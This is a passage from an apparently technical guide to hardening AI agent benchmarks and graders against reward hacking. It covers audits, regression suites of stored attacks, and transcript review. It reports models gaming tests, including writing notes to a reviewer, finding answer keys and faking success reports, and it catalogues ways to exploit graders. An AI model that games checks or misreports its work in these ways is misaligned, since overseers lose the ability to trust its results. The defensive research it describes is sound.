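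Some researchers set impossible tasks on purpose. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, in which the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions. Anthropic has added a cyber exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. Such tasks measure how an agent behaves under pressure, and testers should exclude them from any ability score.

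### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove unfair tasks from the original SWE-bench. Engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

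They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of all the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8 per cent, they required functions that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names. A second correct solution that used another name would have revealed the problem.

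The faults OpenAI describes cause tests to reject correct solutions. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, and its 59.4 per cent fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the 500, so if nobody could pass any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6 per cent, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9 per cent.

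GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a parameter that was required by the tests but left out of the task description, and roughly when the software's developers had introduced it. A pass on a nearly impossible task can therefore indicate that the solution was in the model's training data.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the benchmark's tests sometimes reject correct fixes and sometimes pass incomplete ones. In 9.4 per cent of tasks, the problem engineers named most often was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. The corresponding figure from a review assisted by AI agents was 4.1 per cent.

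### Separating the environment's variation from the model's

An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next because the model chose differently or because the environment behaved differently. To tell these apart, the tester can first replay the reference solution many times. It takes the same actions each time, so any change in its grade comes from the environment or the grader.

A script that fails 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing twenty times in a row, so twenty passes are weaker evidence than they seem. After n passes and no failures, a failure rate of up to about 3/n remains plausible. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 replays, which is feasible because replays don't need a model to play the agent.

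The tester can isolate the grader by grading the same saved result repeatedly. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave the MCP-Atlas judge identical input twice, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

The next step is to repeat the agent's runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models under two harnesses and two settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's lowest and highest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word, didn't remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and small early differences led to different solutions.

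A stable script doesn't guarantee a stable environment for an agent, which may install large packages or start programs that the script never uses. The tester also has to vary the computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings and the same model, harness and tasks throughout. Three of the settings show the pattern:

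| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the task's specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the specification, mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the extra resources made the tasks easier by allowing methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing large software packages and run out of memory under a tight limit, while others write the calculations themselves. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, Anthropic found that five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

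Time limits can matter even more. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing the memory and time limits raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by about 5 to 10 points, mostly on a few tasks that had repeatedly run out of time. Buchanan and colleagues found that a longer time limit closed a 20-point gap between harnesses running GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4 mini, it cut a 30-point gap to 5 points, meaning that much of the apparent difference in ability between the harnesses was a difference in speed.

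There is less evidence on server load. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* notes that parallel runs share network bandwidth, so downloads take longer and leave less time for the task. Anthropic has seen pass rates change with the time of day but hasn't measured the effect. Testers comparing two models can alternate between them so that both run under similar conditions.

Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a certain amount of resources and setting a higher limit at which the system stops the run. The two levels should be close enough that scores at either differ only by chance. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test conditions are known to match.

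Testers also need a rule for which failures to rerun. *InfraBench* (2026) repeats a run without grading it if the set-up fails before the agent starts. Once the agent has started, the run counts, even if the agent cuts its own network connection. Otherwise an agent could get another attempt by breaking its environment.

### One success or twenty

With repeated runs, a tester can measure both whether an agent can do a task and whether it does so reliably. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k pass. If a task has c passes in m runs, the estimates are

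pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The tester then averages each measure over all tasks. With 15 passes in 20 runs, for example, pass@3 is 99 per cent and pass^3 is 40 per cent. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary pass rate.

Microsoft's 20 runs of every ThinkingBox task give these results for three of the models, in per cent:

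| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36 | 91.12 | 25.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91 | 70.02 | 13.81 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66 | 84.22 | 3.16 |

GPT-5.4 passed 128 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts and never passed 45. If every attempt had the same independent 65.36 per cent chance of success, it would pass only about 0.02 per cent of tasks all 20 times. Its success therefore depends heavily on the task, and the average alone doesn't show how reliable it is. The 45 tasks it never passed are worth checking for faults, starting with those that no other model passed either.

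Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 have almost the same pass rate, but Kimi-K2.6 solves more tasks at least once, while Opus 4.6 has more tasks that it solves every time. A programmer who can test several solutions and keep one that works may prefer Kimi-K2.6. A hotel serves each customer once, so it needs an agent that succeeds consistently.

Environment faults distort both pass^k and pass@k more as k grows. If the environment randomly fails 1 per cent of correct runs, a perfect agent has a pass^20 of only 82 per cent. False passes inflate pass@k, just as they inflate results when a developer keeps whichever of eight attempts an LLM judge passed.

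### The margin of error

Suppose an agent passes 60 per cent of 500 independent tasks, with one run each. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022

The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 4 points either way, so the agent's pass rate on tasks of this kind is probably between 56 and 64 per cent. The margin is wider if many of the tasks come from the same project, because they aren't fully independent.

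Repeating the runs reduces this margin only slightly. In ten runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent based on the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. A single run has a margin of about 4.2 points, and averaging ten runs reduces it only to about 3.7, because most of the uncertainty comes from which 500 tasks the benchmark contains. Repeated runs help more when the aim is to find out which of two agents does better on those particular tasks. For estimating how an agent will do on new tasks, adding tasks usually helps more than adding runs.

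## Building an adversarial regression suite

When software engineers fix a bug, they usually write a regression test that reproduces it and run that test after every later change, in case the bug comes back. The builder of an agent evaluation can treat cheating the same way, by storing a script for each known way to score without doing the task. These scripts form an adversarial regression suite, and the grader must keep failing all of them.

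The do-nothing agent and the nearly right solutions test whether a grader detects missing work. The scripts in this suite can also do things no honest agent would, such as leaving a false test report where the grader might read it.

### What a case contains

Suppose the grader for the quiet-room task once passed agents that only claimed to have added the preference. After repairing it, the builder could store this case:

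```
flaw:             the grader accepts the agent's message as proof
starting state:   booking without special requests, ticket open
scripted attack:  send the correct closing message, change no records
expected grade:   fail, on the booking check
honest solution:  add the preference, solve the ticket,
                  send the same closing message
expected grade:   pass
control:          on the old, flawed grader, the attack still passes
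```

The honest solution guards against a repair that goes too far, since a grader that failed every run would defeat every attack.

Running each attack against the original flawed grader, as a control, guards against a broken attack script. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes two such faults in its own software. One program looked up stored attacks by their position in a results file, but a later run had replaced the file, so 19 of the 20 attacks it used were not the ones that had worked before. Another program applied whichever parts of an attack still fitted the code, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither fault raised an error, and either could make a grader look safer than it is. The builder should therefore store the exact files of each attack and keep a copy of the flawed grader. If an attack no longer succeeds against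 that copy, the test case needs repair.

### Where cases come from

Past incidents are a good source of test cases because they involve exploits that have already worked. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. A regression test for the caveat problem could grade the same answer with and without needless caveats, and fail if the caveats increase the reward.

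Reviewed transcripts contain similar cases, and some researchers publish collections of them. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) contains 3,632 successful attacks on command-line tasks, drawn from more than 40,000 attempts on 1,860 tasks. Later papers based on the same attacks report between 323 and 409 hackable tasks, perhaps because they differ in how they count tasks shared between benchmarks.

The builder can also ask a language model to attack the grader, but has to check the attacks it produces. Rajan asked a model for patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the problem. When the model hadn't seen the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing patches were that solution. If the builder stored one of these as an attack, the grader would have to reject correct work to pass the suite. The builder should compare each supposed attack with the reference solution, first as text and then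 by running both on the same inputs.

The number of flaws the search finds depends on the attacker. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan found that Claude Sonnet 4 could pass 22.4 per cent with a patch that behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 57.8 per cent this way on average. Some of those patches may be valid alternatives. The rates fall to 8.2 and 21.8 per cent if we count only differences on inputs that the task describes. The tests were the same for both models, so a builder should repeat the search when a stronger model appears.

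### Eight kinds of flaw

A catalogue of flaws helps builders write test cases for attacks nobody has tried yet. Wang and colleagues reviewed reported reward hacks, including the SWE-bench case, and sorted their causes into eight classes. They also wrote a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark builders. The table gives a defensive test for each class, based partly on that checklist.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Stored test |
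|---|---|---|
| No isolation | The agent and the grader share files or processes | The script leaves harmless marker files wherever it can write; none may be present where grading takes place |
| Answers within reach | The agent can read or download the solution | The builder puts a unique code word in the answers; a search of everything the agent can reach must not find it |
| Grader runs the agent's text as code | An answer can change the grader | The script submits a harmless sum as its answer; the grader must compare the text and not calculate it |
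| Judge follows the agent's text | An answer can instruct the LLM judge | The builder adds a claim of approval to failed runs; the verdicts must not change |
| Weak string matching | A vague or overlong answer matches | The script lists the right answer among wrong ones; it must fail |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some results skip a check | The script submits empty and malformed results; the grader must fail them and keep them in the average |
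| Trust in the agent's output | The grader believes a report the agent could have written | The script leaves the task undone with a false success report; it must fail |
| Excessive permissions | The agent can do more than the task needs | From the agent's account, the script tries to reach an outside server and change protected files; both attempts must fail |

A permission that looks harmless on its own can make another flaw much worse. For example, unrestricted network access may give an agent nothing useful until someone publishes the answers online. The suite should therefore test permissions directly, even when no known attack uses them.

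### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for these flaws and prove that they matter. For the experiments, published in May 2026, the coding agent was Claude Code. An audit has three stages:

1. BenchJack reads the benchmark's code to find out how it starts a run, where it computes the score and which of the grader's inputs an agent could influence. It also lists every task.
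2. It checks the benchmark for each class of flaw, with help from programs that search code for risky patterns, and records which tasks each flaw affects.
3. It writes an attack, runs it through the benchmark's official software and improves it until the score stops rising.

The rules are meant to limit the attack to what a tested model could do. BenchJack may not change the benchmark beforehand or rely on a tester's setup mistake. The attack must use an ordinary agent and only the information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. Scripted replies usually replace the model's own.

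BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which combines different kinds of task, the attack worked on 300 of 903 tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. Isolation failures were relatively few, but they tended to expose every task in a benchmark.

The WebArena result is less reliable than the others because, on some tasks, the program that stood in for the agent's model also answered as the LLM judge, which a real agent couldn't do. The audit shows that these attacks are possible, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how often models use them in normal runs.

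The same team had audited eight benchmarks a little earlier. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's attack scored 73 per cent on OSWorld in April. In the May paper, the attack succeeded on all 369 OSWorld tasks. A more thorough search probably explains the difference, so a benchmark that passes one audit may fail the next even if it has not changed.

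### What happened after the repairs

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair each benchmark, using the successful attack and the list of flaws. When they reran the original attacks, almost none succeeded. A regression suite containing only those attacks would have reported that the repairs worked. But BenchJack then searched the repaired benchmarks again, with these results:

| Benchmark | Tasks hacked before the repair (%) | Tasks hacked by a new attack (%) | Remaining weakness |
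|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100 | 100 | Agent and grader share a container |
| MLE-bench | 99 | 99 | The agent can recover the hidden answers from public data |
| Terminal-Bench | 100 | 95 | Agent and grader share a container |
| SkillsBench | 90 | 90 | Agent and grader share a container |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 80 | The grader trusts output produced alongside the agent's code |
| NetArena | 99 | 69 | The agent's code runs inside the grader's process |
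| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | 23 | The grader still trusts some output from the test container |
| AgentBench | 33 | 15 | Some checks run in the agent's container |
| OSWorld | 100 | 8 | The agent can declare a task impossible without giving a reason |
| WebArena | 100 | 6 | Some string checks accept an answer full of guesses |

New attacks succeeded wherever the agent's code still shared an environment with the tests or the grader. MLE-bench failed for a different reason, and a separate grading environment would not have prevented it. The repair had removed the hidden answers from the agent's container, but the data they came from were public and the agent had open network access.

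Changing a benchmark's design can greatly limit new attacks. The repair to SWE-bench Pro closed the network, made the working folder read-only and moved the program that interprets test results out of the container. New attacks then worked only on the Python projects. By contrast, one repair to OSWorld only required the agent to take a few actions before declaring a task impossible, and the new attack met this requirement with actions that did nothing.

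Wang and colleagues then repeatedly repaired and re-attacked the four benchmarks at the bottom of the table. After three rounds, fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks in each remained hackable, and WebArena and OSWorld reached zero. The share fell less for AgentBench than for the others because only a third of its tasks were hackable at the start. BenchJack could no longer find an attack on WebArena or OSWorld, but a stronger attacker might.

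*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that separated the grader from the agent before making any other repair. The researchers moved grading for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into a new container and copied in only the files each task was meant to produce. A single model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then alternated between attacking and repairing the graders for up to 15 rounds. Finally, Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, attacked the resulting graders in three ways. The table gives the success rate of each attack and the rate at which Claude Opus 5 solved the tasks honestly, both in per cent.

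| Version | Honest solutions | Attacks, task only | Attacks, with published methods | Attacks, with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separate grading | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After the rounds of repair | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Separate grading stopped most of the published attacks but hardly affected an attacker that could read the grader's code, which could still exploit weak checks. Even after all the repairs, that attacker succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts. Publishing a grader therefore has a real drawback, but the attackers in this experiment also saw the tests, so the result doesn't show how much a builder would lose by publishing the scoring code and keeping the test inputs secret.

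Zeng and colleagues also compared repeated rounds of attack and repair with a single repair based on stored attacks. They collected up to 15 successful attacks per task on the separated version and gave them all to the repairing model at once, with the same safeguards for honest work. After this single repair, the code-reading attacker still succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time, 20 percentage points more than after repeated rounds. In the repeated rounds, the attacker could look for weaknesses in the new checks after each repair, whereas the stored attacks were collected before those checks existed. A builder needs both stored attacks to catch the return of old flaws and renewed search to find new ones.

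In that search, the attacker should be able to read the grader's code, even if the agents under test can't. When the repairs were based on a search without this access, Claude Opus 5's attacks still succeeded 91.2 per cent of the time once it could read the code.

### Repairs that reject honest work

BenchJack's loop had an attacker and a repairer but no check that honest solutions still passed. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran a loop on KernelBench that tested each repair only against the reference solution. The final grader blocked all the test attacks, but it also rejected every honest solution by both models tested. The repairs had disabled a standard way of submitting GPU programs, one that the reference solution didn't use.

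One intermediate version of the grader accepted 94 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions but only 22 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's, because the two models tended to write their programs differently. Anyone comparing the models on that version would have seen a large gap that came mostly from the grader. The next versions used a broader repair copied from other tasks and no longer included this partial fix.

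After Zhong and colleagues had a model relax the two excessive restrictions, the final version accepted 98 per cent of Gemini's honest solutions and 92 per cent of Claude's, and still blocked all the attacks. But when they relaxed an earlier version in the same way, 61 per cent of Gemini's unaided attacks succeeded. That version had blocked those attacks only by rejecting honest work too. The builder therefore has to rerun both the attacks and the honest solutions after any change to a grader.

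On Terminal-Bench, the loop included a model that attempted each repaired task honestly, but the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76.1 to 65.2 per cent. One repaired task compared part of a statistical calculation with the reference, which rejected programs that used a slightly different formula.

A repair that rejects honest solutions can cause more grading errors than it prevents. Suppose an agent honestly solves 60 per cent of its tasks and gets a false pass on 2 per cent of its failures. The grader then misgrades 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.8 per cent of all runs. If a repair removes these false passes but rejects a tenth of the honest solutions, the grader misgrades 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 per cent. For a one-off test of an agent that rarely cheats, the builder would do better to keep the old grader and inspect suspicious passes by hand. The repair matters more when the grader is used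 for training, because training reinforces rewarded hacks and can make a rare one common.

Zeng and colleagues check every repair in three ways. A reviewing model rejects repairs that weaken the tests or change what the task requires. Known honest solutions must still pass. A model that has seen neither the reference solution nor the grader then attempts the task from scratch. Honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 passed 91.2 per cent of the time with all three checks and 71.2 per cent without them. The checks also made the graders slightly easier to attack, raising the code-reading attacker's success rate from 57.5 to 63.1 per cent.

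The new attempt catches problems that stored solutions miss. On one task, all 11 stored solutions still passed after a repair, but the repaired task no longer copied a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. The repairing model restored the file and kept the added protection. Each new honest solution then joins the stored set.

Builders who use language models to write the repair tests should run every test on both the reference solution and the attack. When Rajan did this, 65 of 105 tests rejected the reference solution. Asking another model to judge whether a test blocks the attack is a poor substitute for running it. Rajan could check 42 of the judge's positive verdicts on tests that accepted the reference solution, and 16 were wrong because the test also accepted the attack.

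### Keeping some attacks hidden

A person or model that knows every attack in the suite can block those specific attacks without fixing the flaws they exploit. The builder should therefore withhold some attacks from whoever writes the fixes, then test the fixes against them.

Zhong and colleagues did this with methods that other teams had published. On KernelBench, they turned 15 methods into 133 attacks, whose success rate fell from 62 per cent before the repairs to zero afterwards. On Terminal-Bench, the success rate of eight methods fell from 50 to 39 per cent. All eight interfered with software that the agent and the grader shared. Unlike the repairs by Zeng and colleagues, these left the agent and the grader in one container.

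The builder should divide the attacks into known and hidden sets by method. If ten scripts use the same trick with different file names and the repairer sees five of them, the other five test very little. When a hidden attack succeeds, the builder can first tell the repairer only the class of flaw it exploits. This encourages a general repair and keeps the attack usable for checking the result. Once the repairer has seen the script, it belongs with the known attacks and the builder needs a new hidden one.

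If a language model writes the repairs, the hidden attacks must be stored outside every folder it can read. Published attacks may also have been in its training data, so at least some of the hidden ones should be new. It helps to hide a few honest solutions as well, because a repairer can fit the grader to the honest solutions it has seen just as easily as to the attacks.

### When to run the suite

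The builder should rerun the whole suite after every change to the tasks, the grader or the harness, including updates to the software they depend on and to the model behind an LLM judge. Testing only the changed part isn't enough. On KernelBench, a repair copied from work on other tasks broke honest solutions.

Any of these results should block a release:

- An attack passes.
- An honest solution fails.
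- A case crashes or doesn't finish.
- An attack no longer succeeds on the flawed grader kept as its control.

A crash must count as a failure because an attack that never ran doesn't test the grader. If the builder can't fix a flaw in time, they should remove the affected task from the scored set until it is fixed.

Some tasks can't be adequately fixed by changing the grader. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. The container looks the same afterward whether the agent overwrote the file first or only deleted it. The builder has to drop the task or redesign the environment, for example by recording what the agent writes to the disk.

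Each release needs its own version number, which testers should publish with every score. But readers can't tell from a version number which flaws the builder has closed. Rajan found four false passes among published runs on version 2 of Terminal-Bench. Version 2.1 repaired many tasks but fixed none of the faults behind those passes. A short public list of the flaws that the suite covers, without the attack scripts, would help readers judge a release.

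Scores from two versions of a test can be compared only if some older models are also run on the new version. Suppose model A scores 60 per cent on version 1 and model B scores 66 on version 2, so B appears to lead by 6 points. If A scores only 52 on version 2, B's lead on the same test is 14 points. Without rerunning A, nobody could separate the improvement in models from the change in the test. Scores can also change quickly between audits. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, before the company audited the benchmark.

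If only the grader has changed, the tester can regrade saved submissions instead of paying for new runs. Rajan wrote new tests for eight DeepSWE tasks after confirming 12 false passes on them. The new tests rejected 31 of the 437 submissions that had passed those tasks, including the 12 confirmed false passes. The other 19 still need review, because a new test can also be wrong. If the starting state, the tools or the harness has changed, the tester has to rerun the old models, because they might have acted differently under the new conditions.

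### What no successes in 100 attempts means

Suppose an attacking model makes 100 separate attempts on a repaired grader and none succeeds. The 3/n rule for replays of a reference solution applies here too, and puts the upper limit on the model's true success rate at about 3 per cent. The rule is an approximation, and for small n it is better to use the exact limit:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The test supports this limit only for that attacker with the same instructions and information, not for a stronger model or a new method. Running one fixed script 100 times doesn't support the limit either, since repeating the same actions provides little more evidence than a single run.

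The upper limit on the attack success rate in the KernelBench result depends on whether we count attacks or methods. No successes in 133 attacks gives a limit of 2.2 per cent. But the attacks used only 15 methods, about nine times each, and attempts at one method tend to succeed or fail together. If we count methods, no successes in 15 leaves a rate of up to 18 per cent plausible. The 18 per cent figure is the better guide to whether a new method would succeed, though it still assumes that the new method resembles the published ones.

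Zhong and colleagues also describe a flaw that many attempts missed. KernelBench scores a program by how much faster it runs than a reference program, so an agent can raise its score by slowing the reference down. In 49 attempts on one task, a model that couldn't read the grader's code never tried this, while attackers that could read the code succeeded with it twice. Timing the two programs in separate processes prevents this exploit.

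Training also involves far more attempts than a typical test. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 100 attempts will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A training run with 100,000 attempts would reward it about 100 times.

Builders can also watch for known flaws during real runs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places a folder containing the solution and the tests in the environment of each of its 89 tasks, then records whether the agent opens it. Every recorded access is real, but the benchmark counts an agent that cheats in some other way as honest. The measured rate of cheating is therefore a minimum, and a rate of zero shows only that no agent opened the folder.

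### Anthropic's freeze of its training environments

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed them before and during training, but a person had to decide on each one it flagged, and new faults appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. The company had also found that misconfigured software sometimes trained models on their private reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

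In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software so that environments and rewards had to follow a common specification, while the people responsible for individual environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to be recertified before it returned to training.

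The second certification matters because a repair can introduce a new fault, as happened with the KernelBench graders. But the process still depended on people's judgement. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer, and it has since been tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. A regression suite can help if reviewers have to store the suspected attack as a case and show that the grader rejects it before they dismiss a warning.

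Anthropic suspects that this work prevented more serious incidents, but its evidence is indirect. The model it had deliberately trained on hackable environments behaved much worse in simulations than its released models did, which suggests that removing such environments is worthwhile. Anthropic didn't train an otherwise identical model without the freeze, so the comparison can't isolate the freeze's effect.

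### What it costs

Running a stored script takes machine time but no language model, unless an LLM judge does the grading. Searching for attacks and checking repairs cost more. Zhong and colleagues spent about $5,000 on model use for all their experiments, and their main KernelBench runs used a machine with eight GPUs for about 48 hours. Rajan spent $14.36 on model use to check the attacks on 49 SWE-bench tasks. A small team can afford a basic suite, though a large benchmark with slow tasks will cost far more.

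Engineers' time can be the larger expense. Dan and colleagues' repair of SWE-Bench Pro took 404 hours of engineers' work and changed or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible, and found 23 that accepted a wrong solution. One passing program was a table of answers for the 16 inputs in the tests. This kind of attack exploits gaps in the tests without tampering with the grader, so separate grading can't prevent it. For each of the 23 tasks, a language model wrote an additional test that the reference solution passed and the attack failed.

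## Reviewing transcripts and scoring runs that broke the rules

An agent can reach the right result in a way the task forbids. Suppose the hotel lets an agent open a booking only after the customer has given the booking reference. The customer in the quiet-room task can't find the reference, so the agent searches by surname, opens the booking and adds the preference. The final records and closing message match what the grader expects, so the run passes. A builder who foresaw this violation could check for it in the log of tool calls, but someone has to read the transcript to find violations that nobody foresaw.

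Some violations are very hard to foresee. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes runs on BrowseComp, a test of web research, in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and then searched for the answer key. Anthropic found two runs where this succeeded and sixteen where it failed. A grader that checked only the final answers would have passed the two successful runs.

An implausible score is sometimes the first sign that a model has cheated. At Poolside, the SWE-Bench Pro score of a model in training jumped by 20 per cent over a weekend, to about 64 per cent, with no similar gain on other benchmarks. The model had been copying answers from the project history, and reading a sample of runs revealed other kinds of cheating. But a model that cheats on one task in fifty produces no visible jump, so testers should review transcripts even when scores look normal.

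### Writing the rubric

A review starts with a rubric, a list of violations with examples of what counts and what doesn't. For the hotel task, it might begin like this:

| Violation | Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a booking without its reference | The agent searches by surname after the customer says the reference is lost | The agent asks the customer to look for the confirmation email |
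| Using material meant for the grader | The agent reads the expected records and copies them | The agent lists a folder and opens nothing in it |
| Inventing an approval | The agent records that a manager agreed, without asking one | The agent tells the customer that a manager would have to agree |
| Other | The agent gets the result by any other route the instructions rule out | The agent makes permitted calls in an unusual order |

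The rubric must match the instructions the agent received. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed its old evaluations, it found that some of its rules were missing or too broad. It had never told agents not to look up solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. On CVE-Bench, it had banned looking up "any additional information" about a software flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that clearer instructions also reduced false alarms in its reviews.

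If an agent finds the answer online and nobody told it not to search, the result is invalid even though the agent broke no stated rule. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* would still count this as cheating, because it defines cheating by whether the measurement is valid. Reviewers should therefore record separately whether the run still measures the intended ability and whether the agent disobeyed an instruction. They need the first to score ability and the second to decide whether to trust the agent with real work.

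Clear rules make violations easier to classify, but they don't reliably prevent them. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR in which a model hacked its task in 80 per cent of attempts. The rate was still 80 per cent when the instructions included "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent when they asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. Asking the model not to reward hack lowered the rate only from 80 to 70 per cent.

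### Screening and reading the runs

Reading every transcript takes too long in a large evaluation, so language models usually do the first screening:

1. An LLM reviewer reads each transcript with the rubric and marks possible violations, with the numbers of the messages that contain them.
2. People read the flagged runs. They record whether the agent broke a rule, whether the attempt worked and whether the pass depended on it.
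3. People also read a random sample of the runs that the reviewer didn't flag.
4. The tester corrects the rubric where it led to mistakes, then screens all the transcripts again.
5. Each confirmed exploit becomes a case in the regression suite.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system of this kind, in which three models review each run. Each model receives the rubric, the transcript, the original grade and the intended solution, such as the official fix for a SWE-bench task. The models had mistaken legitimate solutions for cheating, particularly in hacking exercises, and giving them the intended solution made them much more reliable. Each model rates its confidence in each violation from 1 to 10, and CAISI's published results include cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

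Averaging scores can hide a problem that only one reviewer noticed. Scores of 8, 3 and 3 average 4.7, so the run would fall below the threshold even though one reviewer was fairly sure. For the first screening, it is safer to send a run to a person if any reviewer gives it a high score. CAISI recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, such as ones that flag every internet search, because people can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a run that no reviewer flagged. CAISI also used disagreements between reviewers to find unclear rules in the rubric.

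Testers differ on whether the reviewer should know if the run passed. CAISI's reviewers needed to know this because they had trouble inferring it from the transcript. Cursor's auditor, which looked for copied solutions in coding runs, did not have this information. A reviewer that knows a run passed may look harder for cheating there than in failed runs, which would distort any comparison between the two. A tester can avoid this by asking the reviewer to identify violations first, then revealing the grade and asking whether a violation produced the pass.

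Reviewing only the runs that pass takes less work than reviewing them all. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes this approach in GSO, a benchmark in which agents speed up existing code. When a program passes the tests, GPT-5 compares it with an expert's version using a short rubric, and a majority vote over several answers decides whether the improvement is real. This protects the score from false improvements, but it misses violations in failed runs, which a tester needs to count to measure how often an agent tries to cheat.

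### Estimating what the review missed

Suppose a tester has 1,000 runs. The LLM reviewer flags 80, and people confirm violations in 50 of them. People then read a random 100 of the 920 unflagged runs and find 2 more. The estimated number of missed violations is

920 × 2/100 ≈ 18

The tester would estimate about 68 violations in all, of which the screening caught roughly three quarters. But two cases in a sample of 100 are consistent with anything from about 2 to 65 missed violations among the unflagged runs, so the screening may have caught anywhere from fewer than half of the violations to nearly all of them. A tester who wants to correct the score can narrow the range by reading mostly unflagged runs that passed, since a violation in a failed run can't have raised the score.

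A second detection method gives another estimate. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compares two ways of finding reward hacks in one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One looked for unusually high scores, and the other used a model to read the runs. Both found the same two hacks, the model found two more, and the score method found one more. If the two methods miss hacks independently, we can estimate the total as

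(4 × 3) / 2 = 6

where 4 and 3 are the numbers each method found and 2 is the overlap. The methods together found five, so about one was missing. With so few cases, the estimate is very rough. It is also probably too low, because a blatant hack is easy for both methods to find and a subtle one may escape both. The score method doesn't work at all when every pass gets the same score, as in many agent tests.

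### CAISI's review of its own logs

CAISI searched for cheating in transcripts it had collected to measure ability. It divided successful cheating into solution contamination and grader gaming, and a person confirmed each case in the table.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Category | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found solutions or hidden strings online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
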